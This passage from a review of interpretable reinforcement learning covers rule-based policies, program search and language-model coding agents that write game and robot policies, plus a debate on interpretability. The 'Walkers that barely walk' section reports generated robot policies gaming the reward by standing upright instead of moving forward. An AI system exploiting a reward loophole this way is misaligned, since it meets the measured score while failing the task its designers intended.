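where tanh squeezes any number into the range from −1 to 1. Suppose a unit has two inputs, each with a weight of 6. With δ = 1, the second term is 6 − 12 = −6. If both inputs are true, the total is 6 + 6 − 6 = 6, and tanh turns this into almost exactly 1. If only one is true, the total is −6 and the output is almost −1. The unit therefore computes "and". With δ = −1 the second term becomes +6, one true input is enough, and the unit computes "or". A weight of −6 stands for "not", and a weight of 0 means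 that the input doesn't matter.

A layer of "and" units feeds a layer of "or" units, one for each action, which gives rules of the form "turn right if (A and B) or (C and not D)". PPO trains both layers, again with a network as critic. The size of δ rises from 0.1 to 1 during training, because units that start as strict logic may learn no rules. After training, the method removes connections that make no difference, rounds the remaining weights to −6, 0 or 6, and writes out the rules.

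In a short corridor where one cell reverses the controls, this produced a perfect two-line policy: go left in that cell and right everywhere else. A second corridor has three doors, and the agent sees a 3 × 3 patch of cells. A small network learned which facts to extract from the patch and pass to the rules, and Baugh and colleagues then searched for a short description of each fact. One resulting rule is to open the door when a closed door is directly ahead. Of 32 training runs, 25 gave rules that reached the end in the fewest possible steps, and six didn't learn the task.

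The last run failed because of the rounding. The unit for one of its actions had weights of 1.29, 0.76 and 4.33 on three conditions, so the second condition was too weak to trigger the action alone. After rounding, all three weights were 6, and the rules selected two actions at once. In blackjack, with actions drawn from the policy's probabilities, rounding also lowered the win rate from 42.2% to 40.8% and raised the average loss per game from 0.068 to 0.099 of the stake.

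Training rules directly from reward failed completely in the Taxi game, where the agent has to collect a passenger and drive to a hotel. Its only input is a number that encodes the whole situation. Baugh and colleagues successfully trained an ordinary network, but every version of the rules they tried learned to drive around without ever picking anyone up, because an illegal pick-up loses points. They eventually copied the rules from the trained network, but the resulting policies still never completed the job from about three of the 300 starting positions.

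### Q-learning with rules instead of a network

Yang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretable Reinforcement Learning via Rule Ensembles*, keep most of DQN and replace only the network. Each action has its own set of ten rules, and its Q-value is the sum of the weights of the rules that apply:

$$Q(s,a) = \sum_i \beta_{a,i}\,\phi_{a,i}(s)$$

Here $\phi_{a,i}(s)$ is 1 if the rule's condition holds and 0 otherwise. The agent adds up the rules' contributions for each action and takes the action with the highest total. In the mountain car task, where a weak car has to rock back and forth to get out of a valley, one rule subtracts 28.2 from the value of pushing right if the car is stationary or rolling left.

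Training uses a replay memory and a fixed copy of the model to compute the targets, as in DQN. To update an action's rules, the algorithm drops the rule with the smallest weight, refits the others, adds the candidate that best accounts for the remaining error, and refits again. It repeats this until the error stops falling. Because it compares whole conditions, it never needs their derivatives.

| Task | Q-table | DQN | PPO | Rules |
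|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain car | −149.0 | −147.5 | −150.4 | −147.7 |
| Cliff walk | −13.0 | −13.0 | −101.3 | −13.0 |
| Blackjack | 0.464 | 0.464 | 0.455 | 0.464 |
| Taxi | 10.6 | 3.3 | −64.1 | −21.5 |
| Postman, 4 × 4 grid | 34.8 | 23.0 | 24.5 | 34.3 |
| Postman, 5 × 5 grid | 35.8 | 33.8 | −58.1 | 32.5 |
| Postman, 7 × 7 grid | 28.2 | 27.3 | −91.6 | 28.6 |

The rules matched DQN on nearly every task but fell short on Taxi, which Yang and colleagues attribute to the fixed number of rules. But a plain Q-table also matched DQN, so these tasks are too small to need a deep network. The results therefore don't show whether rules could replace DQN where a table is impossible, as in Atari games. PPO did so badly on some of these easy tasks that its settings were probably poor.

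A policy with ten rules per action is also harder to read than it sounds. The mountain car has three actions, so a reader may have to check 30 conditions and calculate three sums to predict one move.

### Searching for rule lists, formulas and programs

A search algorithm can learn without gradients by trying out complete policies and keeping those that earn the most reward. *BASIL* (Shahnazari, Ayyoubzadeh and Keshtparvar, 2025) evolves rule lists this way. It starts with 200 random lists and runs each for five episodes. A list's fitness is its average return minus a penalty for every condition it contains. The algorithm then creates the next generation by swapping rules between the best lists and randomly changing conditions and actions. An archive keeps the best list for each combination of length and typical threshold, so that the search doesn't settle too early on one kind of policy.

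For cart-pole, BASIL found a perfect policy with a single rule after five generations:

```
if angle > -0.02 and angular_velocity > -0.30:  push right
otherwise:                                      push left
```

In typical runs on two other tasks, BASIL scored −88.7 in mountain car, compared with −108.2 for DQN, and −75.1 in acrobot, compared with −94.2. DQN was the only baseline, and its reported scores are from when it first passed the success threshold, so it might have matched BASIL with longer training. BASIL was much faster on cart-pole, taking under 4 seconds compared with 63 for DQN. But five generations of 200 lists, with five episodes each, come to 5,000 episodes, while DQN needed 360. Evolution saves computing time here because running a rule takes almost no computation. It would be a poor choice for a real robot, where every episode takes time and may break something.

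Penalizing extra conditions doesn't remove all redundancy. In the acrobot policy, the last of the three rules chooses the same action as the default, so deleting it would change nothing, and another rule states the same condition twice.

Formulas can evolve in a similar way. Shahnazari and colleagues describe a method by Hein and colleagues that evolves equations using recorded data, without testing them in the environment. In deep symbolic policy, which Landajuela and colleagues introduced in 2021, a neural network writes a formula one symbol at a time. The formula then controls the agent, and the agent's return is the network's training reward, so the network becomes more likely to write formulas like the successful ones. Only the formula is kept at the end. For robots with several motors, however, the method needs a trained policy network as a teacher, and it replaces that network's outputs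 with formulas one by one.

Programs are harder to search because a small change to the text can completely change the behaviour. LEAPS, a method that Trivedi and colleagues published in 2021, is designed to make the search smoother. Its programs control Karel, a simulated robot that moves around a grid and picks up or puts down markers. LEAPS first trains a neural network to turn random Karel programs into short lists of numbers and back again, so that programs with similar behaviour get similar numbers. To solve a task, it picks many lists at random, turns each into a program and runs it. It then picks new lists close to the best ones, and repeats. The result is an ordinary program with loops and conditions, which can run on much larger grids. The search still depends on a network, although LEAPS doesn't imitate a trained policy. Karel's few yes-or-no sensors also keep the programs simple.

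### Scheduling a factory

Hu, Zhang and Baier (2026), in *Scheduling That Speaks*, apply program search to a practical problem with a method called ProRL. In job shop scheduling, each job consists of operations that must run in a fixed order on particular machines, and the aim is to finish all the jobs as early as possible. Factories often use simple dispatching rules, such as doing the shortest operation first. ProRL searches for a program that switches between five of these rules as the work proceeds. This is one of the programs it found, with the inputs renamed:

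```
if 1.00 + 0.79*machine_load - 0.84*free_machines + 1.20*ready_operations
        - 0.84*job_time - 1.84*shortest_time > 0:
    choose the job with the most work remaining
elif -1.11 - 0.24*machine_load + 1.66*free_machines + 1.35*ready_operations
        - 1.98*job_time + 1.46*shortest_time > 0:
    choose the job with the fewest operations remaining
else:
    choose the job with the shortest operation
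```

The five inputs summarize the state of the factory. For example, `free_machines` is 0.5 if half of the machines are available. ProRL randomly changes the program's structure and fits the weights of each new structure by Bayesian optimization, the method NDPS used for its constants. ProRL needs neither a teacher nor a critic. The only reward is the finishing time of the complete schedule, and Hu and colleagues think this is why ProRL beat PPO, whose critic has to estimate the value of a half-finished schedule.

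They tested ProRL on eight public collections of problems and focus on two of them. The table shows how much longer the schedules were than the best known ones, for three sizes from one of these two:

| Jobs × machines | Best single rule | PPO choosing rules | ProRL | Conventional solver, one hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 × 15 | 17.7% | 17.0% | 9.1% | 0.02% |
| 50 × 15 | 15.5% | 14.0% | 5.8% | 0.0% |
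| 100 × 20 | 7.7% | 7.1% | 1.0% | 3.9% |

ProRL beat PPO at every size in these two collections, even with 100 training episodes to PPO's 10,000. It did less well against the strongest neural schedulers, which build complete schedules instead of choosing among five rules. One that samples and improves full schedules beat ProRL at 12 of the 16 sizes. Hu and colleagues trained a separate program for each problem, which took about 22 minutes with the full 10,000 episodes. Their results show that ProRL can find a good program for a known set of jobs, but not that the program would work well on new jobs.

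They limited the programs to a depth of 4 because people find large programs hard to understand. Even four levels can hold 15 conditions with six weights each, or 90 numbers. The short program above is hard to explain in words because each condition weighs five quantities at once, and Hu and colleagues asked ChatGPT to explain it.

The depth limit can hurt performance. Hu and colleagues prove that the largest possible gap between a program's performance and that of the best possible policy shrinks by a constant factor with each extra level. The proof assumes that every condition cuts a region of states into clearly smaller parts. This gets harder with more inputs, because one condition can shorten a region in only one direction. With five inputs, halving a region in every direction takes about five levels, which already exceeds the limit.

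### More inputs and deeper trees

Most of the good results in this section come from very small problems. Mountain car has two inputs, the pendulum three, cart-pole four and acrobot six. The evidence for BASIL comes entirely from such tasks. So does the evidence for SYMPOL outside MiniGrid, except for lunar lander, which has eight inputs and on which SYMPOL did badly. The logic rules and rule ensembles were tested on small grids, corridors and card games. ProRL solves a large practical problem, but people had already reduced it to five inputs and five actions. None of the experiments whose scores are reported above includes an Atari game, even with object-level input.

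The StarCraft battle had the largest input list, with 37 numbers that Silva and colleagues had chosen by hand. Their crisp tree kept about two thirds of the soft tree's score there, and their crisp rule list kept 6%. The number of inputs isn't all that matters, because trees worked well with MiniGrid's many yes-or-no facts. The hard cases seem to be those where the policy has to weigh several continuous measurements together, such as speed, height and tilt.

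Nobody has shown how large a directly trained tree would need to be for a task with many more inputs, but copied trees give some idea. *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation* (2026) reports trees for agents with 50 inputs. Each agent's tree has about 1,800 internal nodes at a depth of 15 and about 4,200 at a depth of 20. Training such a tree directly with SYMPOL would be harder, because SYMPOL starts with every possible node, 32,767 at a depth of 15, and prunes only afterwards. With 50 inputs, it would have to adjust about 1.6 million thresholds and as many scores, several times the number of weights in the network that first learned to play Pong from the screen.

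## Having a language model write the policy as code

Several of the search methods in the previous section change a program at random and keep the changes that raise the reward. A human programmer instead watches the program fail, works out why and rewrites the lines responsible. Coding agents, language models that write, run and revise code in a loop, can now do much the same. Some researchers therefore think hand-written rules, which most AI researchers gave up on decades ago, are worth another try.

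### Why rule systems became too expensive

Weng (2026) argues in *Learning Beyond Gradients* that hand-written rules failed mainly because they took too much work to maintain. A programmer adds a rule to fix one case, but it breaks another, so they add an exception, then an exception to the exception, and eventually nobody dares to delete anything. This was a serious problem for expert systems, which stored specialists' knowledge as large collections of rules.

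A coding agent makes the program much easier to maintain, because it can rerun every old test after each change, read the logs and rewrite tangled code. Weng concedes that an agent that only adds rules will also end up with a mess, so it must regularly merge its patches into simpler rules. Weng also thinks 500 lines in separate, well-tested parts may be easier to maintain than 80 lines that all affect one another.

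This explanation is plausible but probably incomplete. Rule systems also struggled with tasks that experts couldn't put into words, such as recognizing a face, and easier maintenance doesn't help much with those. Weng's evidence comes from separate searches for game and robot policies, so it can't show whether an agent would maintain a rule system well for years.

### Write, run, read, revise

The details differ between studies, but the usual procedure is:

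1. The language model reads a description of the inputs, the available actions and sometimes the reward.
2. It writes a program that turns the inputs into an action.
3. The program plays one or more episodes, and the system records the scores, the positions of objects and sometimes a video.
4. The model reads these records, looks for the cause of the failures and revises the program.
5. The system tests the new version and keeps a copy of the best one so far.

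Steps 3 to 5 repeat until the budget runs out. In most of these studies, the finished program then runs without the language model.

The records in step 4 are the main advantage over evolution, which only compares programs' scores. A replay shows, for example, whether a program scored low in Pong because it moved the paddle too late or because it reversed up and down.

Step 5 is necessary because revisions often make a program worse. In *Code to Control* (2026), Ahmed, Tenenbaum and colleagues found that 72% of the episodes in their Atari runs scored below that run's best earlier episode. An agent's fixes also break things, as human fixes did in the old rule systems, but here the system can simply restore an earlier version. Small edits also can't always repair a program's basic plan, so in *HuGo* (2026), which covers programs for humanoid robots, the model proposes small edits and the search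 stops after three failures in a row.

### Reaching the maximum score in Breakout

Weng maintains EnvPool, a collection of game environments, and wanted programs that needed little compute to test whether the games were working. Weng first asked Codex, OpenAI's coding agent running on GPT-5.4, only for a strategy that solves Breakout, and the result was mediocre. Weng then asked Codex to maintain the whole development loop, with logs, replays and tests.

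Codex first compared the coloured shapes on the screen with the game's 128 bytes of memory to find out which bytes held the positions of the ball and paddle. Its first full program predicted where the ball would come down and scored 99. A later version scored 387. It returned the ball reliably, but the ball had settled into a repeating path that hit no new bricks. Codex found this in the replay and added a rule, rewritten here in simpler notation:

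```
if there has been no reward for 1,024 steps:
    target = landing_point + offset    # offset cycles through 12, -12, 6, -6
else:
    target = landing_point
```

Hitting the ball off-centre sends it in a new direction, and the score rose to 507. The next replays showed the paddle running too far ahead of fast, low balls. Codex made the program look only three steps ahead for these, which raised the score to 839. For the last few bricks, Codex reduced the offset as the ball approached, so that it no longer pulled the paddle away, and corrected for a one-step delay in the paddle's movement. The program then scored the maximum of 864 in all three episodes.

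Codex later replaced the memory bytes with a detector that finds the ball, paddle and bricks by their colours on the screen. This version scored 864 after 14,504 further steps. Weng warns against treating that figure as the number of steps needed to learn Breakout from images, because Codex had already worked out the strategy with the memory version.

### 342 searches on 57 games

Breakout could have been a lucky choice, so Weng ran the same procedure on all 57 Atari games. Each game had three runs with screen images and three with the memory bytes, making 342 searches without human help. The instructions banned neural networks and reading the games' source code, and every step of play counted towards the budget, including failed experiments.

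The table gives the median human-normalized score across games, alongside two standard versions of PPO:

| Policy | After about 1 million steps | After about 10 million steps |
|---|---|---|
| Codex programs, screen images | 0.32 | 0.81 |
| Codex programs, memory bytes | 0.26 | 0.59 |
| PPO, OpenAI Baselines | lower | 0.88 |
| PPO, CleanRL | lower | 0.92 |

The programs were well ahead early on, but PPO had overtaken them by the end. If we take the better kind of input for each game, the programs' final median is 0.83, compared with 0.80 and 0.98 for the two versions of PPO. Weng also gives a median of 1.18 for the best single run in each game, but this picks the luckiest of six runs. The comparison in steps is also rough because Weng's programs chose an action on every frame, while PPO normally holds each action for four frames.

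Results varied widely between games, which the median doesn't show. The programs did relatively well in Asterix, James Bond, Centipede, Bowling, Tennis and Skiing, which was the last game in which Agent57 passed the human score. PPO did far better in Atlantis, Video Pinball, Up'n Down, Assault, Road Runner and Star Gunner. Both approaches scored well above the human reference in Breakout, Krull, Double Dunk, Boxing and Demon Attack.

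The usual kind of program failed on Montezuma's Revenge, which was also DQN's worst game. In an earlier attempt, Codex searched through the states it could reach and got much closer to the first key, but never scored. One of the 342 searches reached 400 points, but its policy is a fixed sequence of 86 short manoeuvres that hardly reacts to the screen. It works because Weng had turned off the random repetition of actions that some Atari tests use, and a single repeated action could probably ruin it. Weng thinks such games need programs that can plan, remember and recover from a mistake, since a list of if-else rules can't represent a long route well.

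### Six games against PPO

Ahmed and colleagues studied fewer games but compared the resources needed for learning in more detail. For Atari, they used Claude Haiku 4.5, a small language model from 2025. It received object-level input but no description of the goal or of how the game responds to actions. It had 20 episodes per run and revised its program after each one.

The resulting programs beat PPO in all six games when PPO had 100,000 steps. With 20 million steps, PPO overtook them in Pong, Breakout and Freeway but stayed behind in Space Invaders, Asterix and Fishing Derby. The programs needed fewer than 60,000 steps in most games. Each score is the median, over three runs, of the best single episode in each run, so it reflects a program's peak performance and may overstate how well it usually plays.

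One revision in Pong accounts for most of the progress there. The old program moved the paddle towards the ball's current height:

```
target = ball.y
stay still if the paddle is within 8 pixels of the target
```

The record of play showed the paddle repeatedly arriving late. The model changed the two lines to:

```
target = ball.y + 5 * ball.dy
stay still if the paddle is within 4 pixels of the target
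```

Here `ball.dy` is the change in the ball's height per step. If the ball is at height 100 and moves 3 pixels per step, the old program aims at 100 and the new one at 115. The score went from −8 to +18 in the next episode. Finding this program took seven calls to the language model and 25,312 steps. The program is almost the same as the earlier Pong formula, which projects the ball's position eight steps ahead instead of five.

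### Changing the physics of Flappy Bird

In Flappy Bird, the player makes a bird flap to get it through gaps between pipes. Ahmed and colleagues' programs learned to survive a full 20,000-step test after about 21,000 steps of practice, while PPO needed 2 million steps to play similarly well. The researchers then changed the game in eight ways without telling the language model.

All three of their best programs still survived the whole test when gravity was stronger, when there was air drag, when the gap was narrower and when gravity increased partway through. Where a program failed, the researchers kept its code and adjusted only its numbers through practice in the changed game. This restored full survival in three of five cases and helped in the other two. Adjusting the numbers couldn't fix the programs for reversed gravity, because a flap then pushes the bird the wrong way and the program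 needs different logic.

Separating the code from its numbers lets an engineer retune a program without calling the language model again and still recognize the program afterwards. The test covers only programs, so it doesn't show that they tolerate such changes better than a network would.

### Walkers that barely walk

For simulated robots, Ahmed and colleagues split the work differently. Claude Opus 4.8, a larger model, wrote a list of 14 quantities that might be useful, such as the body's tilt, its forward speed and a regular wave that could set the rhythm of a gait. A random search then fitted a table of weights $W$ that turns these quantities into a force for each motor:

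$$\text{forces} = W\,\phi(o,t)$$

Here $\phi(o,t)$ is the list of quantities, calculated from the observation $o$ and the time $t$. The half-cheetah has six motors with 14 weights each, or 84 in total. A reader can understand each quantity but must add up 14 terms to predict what one motor will do.

The half-cheetah ran 213 metres in 1,000 steps. Several other robots scored high while hardly moving, because their reward includes a bonus for every step they stay upright. The hopping robot covered 1.5 metres in 1,000 steps and the two-legged walker 3.1 metres. The humanoid typically ended 0.44 metres behind its starting point with a return of 473, to which the bonus contributed 512.

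Ahmed and colleagues report this loophole themselves. Their programs beat methods that plan with a learned model of the robot on nine of ten tasks, but these robots score higher mostly by standing up for longer. A network trained on the same reward could also exploit the loophole, and making the code readable doesn't stop a search from finding a policy that does.

### Hand movements and joint forces

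*When are LLMs Sufficient Policy Optimizers for Sequential RL Tasks?* (Hatgis-Kessell and Brunskill, 2026) examines where a language model can replace a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. Its method, PromptPO, gives Gemini 3 Pro the code for the reward and a description of the inputs and actions, but no information about how the environment responds. In each round the model writes ten policies, receives the results of the best one, and writes a short assessment to guide the next round. It also writes code to summarize each episode, because an episode can have thousands of steps.

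PromptPO matched or beat the best standard algorithm in 15 of 19 environments and needed less than a tenth of the experience in 11:

| Environments | Number | PromptPO compared with the best standard algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Random grid worlds | 5 | matched in all, but neither side solved two of them |
| Ball in a maze | 1 | matched |
| Robot arm, moving the hand | 4 | matched in three, better in one |
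| Insulin, pandemic and traffic simulations | 3 | matched in one, better in two |
| Robots, setting joint forces | 6 | matched or beat in two, worse in four |

The count of 15 is slightly inflated because it includes two grid worlds where both sides failed. In these, the agent had to visit two special squares in the right order before the goal gave a reward. Hatgis-Kessell and Brunskill report retrying one of them with a sentence of explanation, which PromptPO then solved. This kind of hint is hard to give to PPO.

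In both kinds of robot task, the model wrote *proportional controllers*, which push harder the further something is from its target. These work well when an action moves the robot's hand, because the program can guide the hand toward a door handle and slow down as it gets close. They work less well when an action sets the force at each joint, because a hopping robot has to coordinate several joints with precise timing, and no simple rule describes how. Hatgis-Kessell and Brunskill suggest changing the actions where possible, so that the program chooses movements and a lower-level controller calculates the forces.

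Weng's agent, Codex, found a way around this problem for Ant, a four-legged robot. It began with a rhythmic gait that scored about 2,300 and tuned it to about 3,200. It then added a planner that, at every step, tries dozens of small corrections in a copy of the physics simulator and uses the one that works best over the next few steps. The average score rose to about 6,000, within the usual range for deep reinforcement learning. But the planner needs an accurate simulator while the robot is moving, which a policy trained with PPO doesn't need and a real robot may not have.

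### A stronger model with the source code

The newest of these studies, *Do We Still Need Reinforcement Learning*, uses a much stronger agent. Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026) gave Codex, now running on GPT-6 Astra, the source code of each environment. The finished programs received only the same observations as the networks and beat a standard algorithm such as DQN or PPO in 15 of 16 tasks. In a grid world where the agent must fetch a key and open a door, Codex needed 1,789 practice steps to reach the target score, compared with 400,000 for DreamerV3.

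Reading the source code mattered less than one might expect. Programs written without it scored worse in eight tasks, better in three and the same in five, so a good description and some practice were often enough.

Joint control remained the weak point, though the stronger model narrowed the gap with deep reinforcement learning. On a two-legged walker, Codex took about 530,000 steps to reach the target, not many fewer than PPO's 633,000, and DreamerV3 ended with a higher score. Zhang and colleagues also had Codex write policies from fixed recordings, without any practice. On running and hopping robots, these policies scored 59.9 on average, compared with 80.6 for CQL, a deep reinforcement learning method that learns from recordings.

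### Fluids, card games and robot arms

Most of these comparisons give the two sides different amounts of practice, but *Heuristic Learning for Active Flow Control Using Coding Agents* (Garnier, Viquerat and Hachem, 2026) gave coding agents and deep reinforcement learning the same amount of simulation on 13 tasks. One task, for example, was to reduce the drag on a cylinder using small jets. The agents' programs did better than the best network in eight tasks, equally well in two and worse in three. In a turbulent channel, a program cut drag by nearly 40%, compared with about 30% for the network. For a falling film of liquid, the program measures the shape of each wave upstream and waits 11 steps before firing the jet. An engineer can check that this makes physical sense, because the delay is roughly the time the wave takes to arrive.

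In games between two players, the best policy depends on the opponent. Hennes, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Code-Space Response Oracles*, keep a growing collection of programs and repeatedly ask a language model to write a new one that beats the current mixture. They scored each method by its average winnings minus an estimate of how badly an opponent could exploit it. In repeated rock-paper-scissors against 43 programs from old competitions, their best version scored 122, while the same procedure with neural networks scored −532. A large language model that chose every move itself scored 155. In a small version of poker, their best version scored 44.9, compared with 39.8 for a standard equilibrium solver and −45.0 for the networks.

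In *RHO* (Elmaaroufi, Svegliato and colleagues, 2026), a coding agent evolved a whole repository of files to control robot arms. The final code succeeded in 70% of 700 attempts at seven tasks. The earlier record, 68%, came from a system that could call a language model up to 66 times during a single attempt. Without the repeated testing of the evolutionary loop, a coding agent succeeded in only 30% of attempts. The robot still almost never fitted a nut onto its peg, which requires very precise movements.

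### What the model knew beforehand

PPO starts with random weights, while a language model has been trained on text about Atari, control engineering and probably most public benchmarks. A model trained on strategy guides and source code for Breakout doesn't have to learn how the ball moves by trial and error. In one test, PromptPO reproduced the layout of a standard maze from memory, without internet access, and Hatgis-Kessell and Brunskill had to design a new maze. The same could have happened less visibly in other tests.

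The random grid worlds were an attempt to rule out memorization. Each board was new, and the model wasn't told which squares were walls, traps or slippery ground. It still matched the standard algorithms, often by writing a textbook planning method that estimates from experience what each square does. But the model relied on already knowing how to plan, and grid worlds are among the most common textbook examples. The flow-control results are also hard to explain by memory alone, since one of the two task collections was only published in 2026, though the underlying physics is well known.

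Hatgis-Kessell and Brunskill call their comparison "intentionally asymmetric" and defend it on practical grounds, arguing that someone who needs a traffic controller can choose either method and has no reason to ignore what a language model has already learned. This defense is good for an engineer but less convincing for a researcher who wants to know which method learns better from experience, because the programs' small step counts leave out everything the model learned beforehand. The programs' advantage should also shrink on tasks that people have written little about.

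### Computation that the step count leaves out

A step count also leaves out the language model's work during the search. Weng says the Atari comparison doesn't count reading logs, watching videos or writing code. A search can therefore take few steps but still use a lot of computation.

The few published figures suggest that the cost per task is modest. Garnier and colleagues paid about $12 per task for Codex. Ahmed and colleagues used 487,000 tokens for one search in each of their six games, a small amount by current standards. Zhang and colleagues ran their much larger model at its highest reasoning setting and mention its cost as a limitation. These figures exclude the cost of training the language model, which developers spread over a huge number of other uses.

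Which method is cheaper depends on how much each environment step costs. Atari games run so fast that avoiding millions of steps saves little money. Fluid simulations can be slow and real robots wear out, so in those settings spending a few dollars on a language model could save much more. The finished program also runs quickly, taking 11 microseconds to choose an action on Ahmed and colleagues' hardware, compared with 77 for the PPO network.

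### Inputs with names

Most of these programs start from inputs that people have already organized. Ahmed and colleagues used the OCAtari object lists, and the robot programs received clearly labeled joint angles and speeds. The programs in *Discovering Cooperative Pipelines* (2026), which covers games where agents must cooperate, could read the entire game state and call ready-made pathfinding functions. The robot-arm code relied on existing routines for perception and movement. In a post on PromptPO (2026), Hatgis-Kessell concludes that the method can't use images because it needs inputs a language model can reason about.

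Weng's results show that this limit isn't absolute. In half of the Atari searches, Codex started from screen images and wrote its own detectors. These searches did better than the ones that started from memory bytes, perhaps because a paddle is easier to recognize in a picture than in 128 unlabelled numbers. For a fight against monsters in VizDoom, a first-person shooter, Codex also wrote a program that finds enemies and supplies by their colours.

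Games draw the same object in the same few colours every time, while a real dog can appear in any pose, light or background. Weng can't imagine an agent solving ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, in pure Python without a neural network. Giving a program more information doesn't always help. When Garnier and colleagues added measurements from the whole flow around a cylinder, the best program's score fell to −0.33, from −0.12 with the original sensors.

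### A deep network as the programmer

These studies show that, for some tasks, nobody has to train a new network and the finished policy can be ordinary code. They can't show that deep learning is unnecessary, because language models are themselves deep networks. Zhang and colleagues question the need for reinforcement learning on each separate task, but expect that some complex control tasks will still benefit from it.

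A language model writes the policy from general knowledge, without training on the task, whereas distillation needs a teacher that can already do the task. This also avoids the representation gap, because the model searches directly for a good program instead of imitating a network. The drawback, as with constructability, is that the language model is itself opaque, so people have to check the code it writes.

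The approach also complicates the Bitter Lesson, because the rules look hand-built but come from a general method that has used enormous amounts of computation. Better models also seem to write better policies. On seven of the flow-control tasks, Garnier and colleagues' agents had average scores ranging from 0.50 with Gemini 3 Pro to 1.13 with GPT-5.5, where 1 means matching the best network. Readable policies can therefore benefit from larger networks while remaining code. Hatgis-Kessell and Brunskill note that a model trained on human writing may not get far beyond human ideas about how to solve a task, though this is still an open question.

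Weng expects the two approaches to work together. In the robot Weng sketches, small networks would recognize objects, code would handle rules, safety limits and recovery from mistakes, and a language model would revise the code as new failures occurred. Perception would still be opaque, but people could read and test the rules that turn it into movement.

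## The case for keeping the network and studying its internals

Some researchers dispute the assumption behind the search for readable policies, that trees, formulas and programs are easier to understand than networks. They argue that any system becomes hard to follow once it has a great many parts that nobody has named, whatever form the parts take. If they are right, replacing networks gains little at scale, and researchers would do better to keep the networks and learn how they work.

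### What the labels contribute

In *Deep Learning Systems Are Not Less Interpretable Than Logic/Probability/Etc* (2022), the AI alignment researcher John Wentworth begins his argument with a small causal diagram. The season affects how much it rains and how often people use a sprinkler, rain or the sprinkler can make the pavement wet, and a wet pavement is slippery. The labels make the diagram look clear, but its calculations don't use them, so replacing "season" and "sprinkler" with random strings would not change its answers. The same mathematics could describe how the season affects a person's exercise and bedroom temperature, and through them their sleep and the next day's work.

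Wentworth takes interpretability to mean finding out what each internal part of a system corresponds to in the world. In a network, a researcher might look for a neuron that responds reliably to trees. A node labelled "tree" in a causal model needs the same investigation, because the label is no evidence that the node tracks trees. Someone who draws a five-node diagram decides in advance what each node means, but nobody does this for a system that learns its own nodes from data. Wentworth suggests we are lucky that deep learning is ahead, because when a network has no labels, it is at least obvious that we don't know what its parts mean.

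The point applies to the Pong policies too. The rule `gap > 4` is clear because people defined `gap` and wrote software to find the ball. If that software mistook part of the scoreboard for the ball, the rule would look just as clear, but the paddle would track the scoreboard. Learned inputs make the problem worse. Baugh and colleagues, for example, had to search for a description of each fact that a small network fed into their logical rules.

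### Replies to Wentworth

Several people who discussed the post thought its title went too far. One reviewer compared a probabilistic program with M unlabelled parameters to a network that needs N for the same task. The program is easier to understand if M is 5 and N is 5,000, but nobody can understand either if M is a trillion and N is a quadrillion. The network is 1,000 times larger in both cases, so the program's advantage depends on whether it is small enough for a person to understand. Many readable policies are, such as the three-node tree for balancing a pole. The reviewer was worried about systems with general, human-like ability, which would probably need billions of learned parts in any form.

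Another commenter argued that structure helps even without labels. A Bayesian network, a probability model like the sprinkler diagram, produces its answers through a known inference procedure, while a neural network can carry out almost any computation. Someone looking for dangerous behaviour therefore has less to inspect in the Bayesian network. If researchers took a neural network apart and found that it was running standard inference on a large Bayesian network, that would be a big advance, even if most of the nodes had no names. Anyone who uses a Bayesian network from the start already knows that their model works this way.

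A third objection was that learning, more than depth, makes a system hard to understand. A person could build a neural network by hand and choose a meaning for every neuron, and the result would be easy to read. People also wrote most of the logical and causal models that are called interpretable by hand. On this view, the difficulty comes from an optimizer choosing the system's parts, so a learned tree can be hard to understand too.

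A researcher in probabilistic programming was more hopeful about learned programs. Program search methods usually use a language whose building blocks people chose for their meaning, so the resulting programs have a readable structure. The researcher also pointed to very large hand-built symbolic models, such as the Unity game engine, Pixar's RenderMan and the epidemic simulator GLEAMviz. There may be no one who understands all of any one of these models, but the researcher considers them far more interpretable than learned neural models. Sceptics replied that a model of everything a person knows might be a billion times more complicated than the programs these methods had found. They also doubted that anyone could put English labels on the intuitions that the physicist Edward Witten uses to think about mathematics.

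Coding agents now write long programs with named variables and comments, so labelling no longer depends on programmers having the time. Wentworth's point still applies, because a variable called `threat_level` may track something other than threat. In a game, a reader can check this by printing the variable at each step and comparing it with the screen. The check is much harder for a concept that nobody knows how to measure.

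### Lipton's senses of interpretability

People in this debate often use "interpretability" for several different properties, which Lipton (2016) separates in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*. He wrote mainly about prediction and left reinforcement learning aside, but most of his distinctions also apply to policies.

The strictest criterion is *simulatability*, which requires that a person can take the inputs and parameters and work through every calculation in a reasonable time. For trees, this depends on whether the person wants to follow one decision or understand the whole model. VIPER's tree that plays Pong perfectly has 769 nodes. If it were balanced, a person could follow each decision in about nine tests, but would have to read 385 leaves to understand the full policy. A network with four inputs, two hidden units and two outputs has 16 adjustable numbers, and a person could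 work through it with a calculator. Lipton concludes that linear models, rule lists and trees aren't inherently interpretable, and that a deep tree can be less transparent than a compact network. Networks for Atari aren't compact, though, so his point is a stronger argument against large trees than for DQN.

*Decomposability* means that each input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive explanation. A test such as "blood pressure over 150" meets this standard. The weights in a formula often seem to meet it too, but they can change with the model's other inputs. In Lipton's example, the association between vaccination and flu risk can be positive or negative, depending on whether the model also includes old age or a weak immune system. The same caution applies to the weights in ProRL's scheduling programs. Lipton also argues that linear models often match deep ones only with heavily engineered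 inputs, which are hard to explain, while a network can start from raw inputs that people understand.

*Algorithmic transparency* concerns how well people understand the learning method. They can prove that training a linear model reaches a unique solution, but they have no such guarantee for deep learning. A readable result doesn't imply a transparent algorithm. BASIL's evolutionary search found a one-line rule for cart-pole, but people can't tell from the rule whether the search would succeed on a new task.

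Finally, *post-hoc interpretability* covers explanations that people produce after training, which may be useful without showing how the model works. Lipton thinks this is the only sense in which human decisions are interpretable. Like Rudin, he also warns that such explanations can mislead. In a system by Krening and colleagues, one model learned to play a game and another learned to describe the first model's strategy by imitating explanations from human players. The descriptions could sound sensible even if the first model was doing something else.

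Lipton advises stating which sense of interpretability a claim relies on. He also cautions against giving up performance for transparency without a good reason. A simple medical model might win doctors' trust sooner but lead to worse care in the long run.

*Mechanistic interpretability* is the attempt to reverse-engineer a trained network. Like post-hoc methods, it happens after training, but it aims to explain the network's actual parts, which would make the network decomposable. Researchers can test their explanations by changing a part and checking whether the behaviour changes as they predicted.

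### Plans inside a Sokoban player

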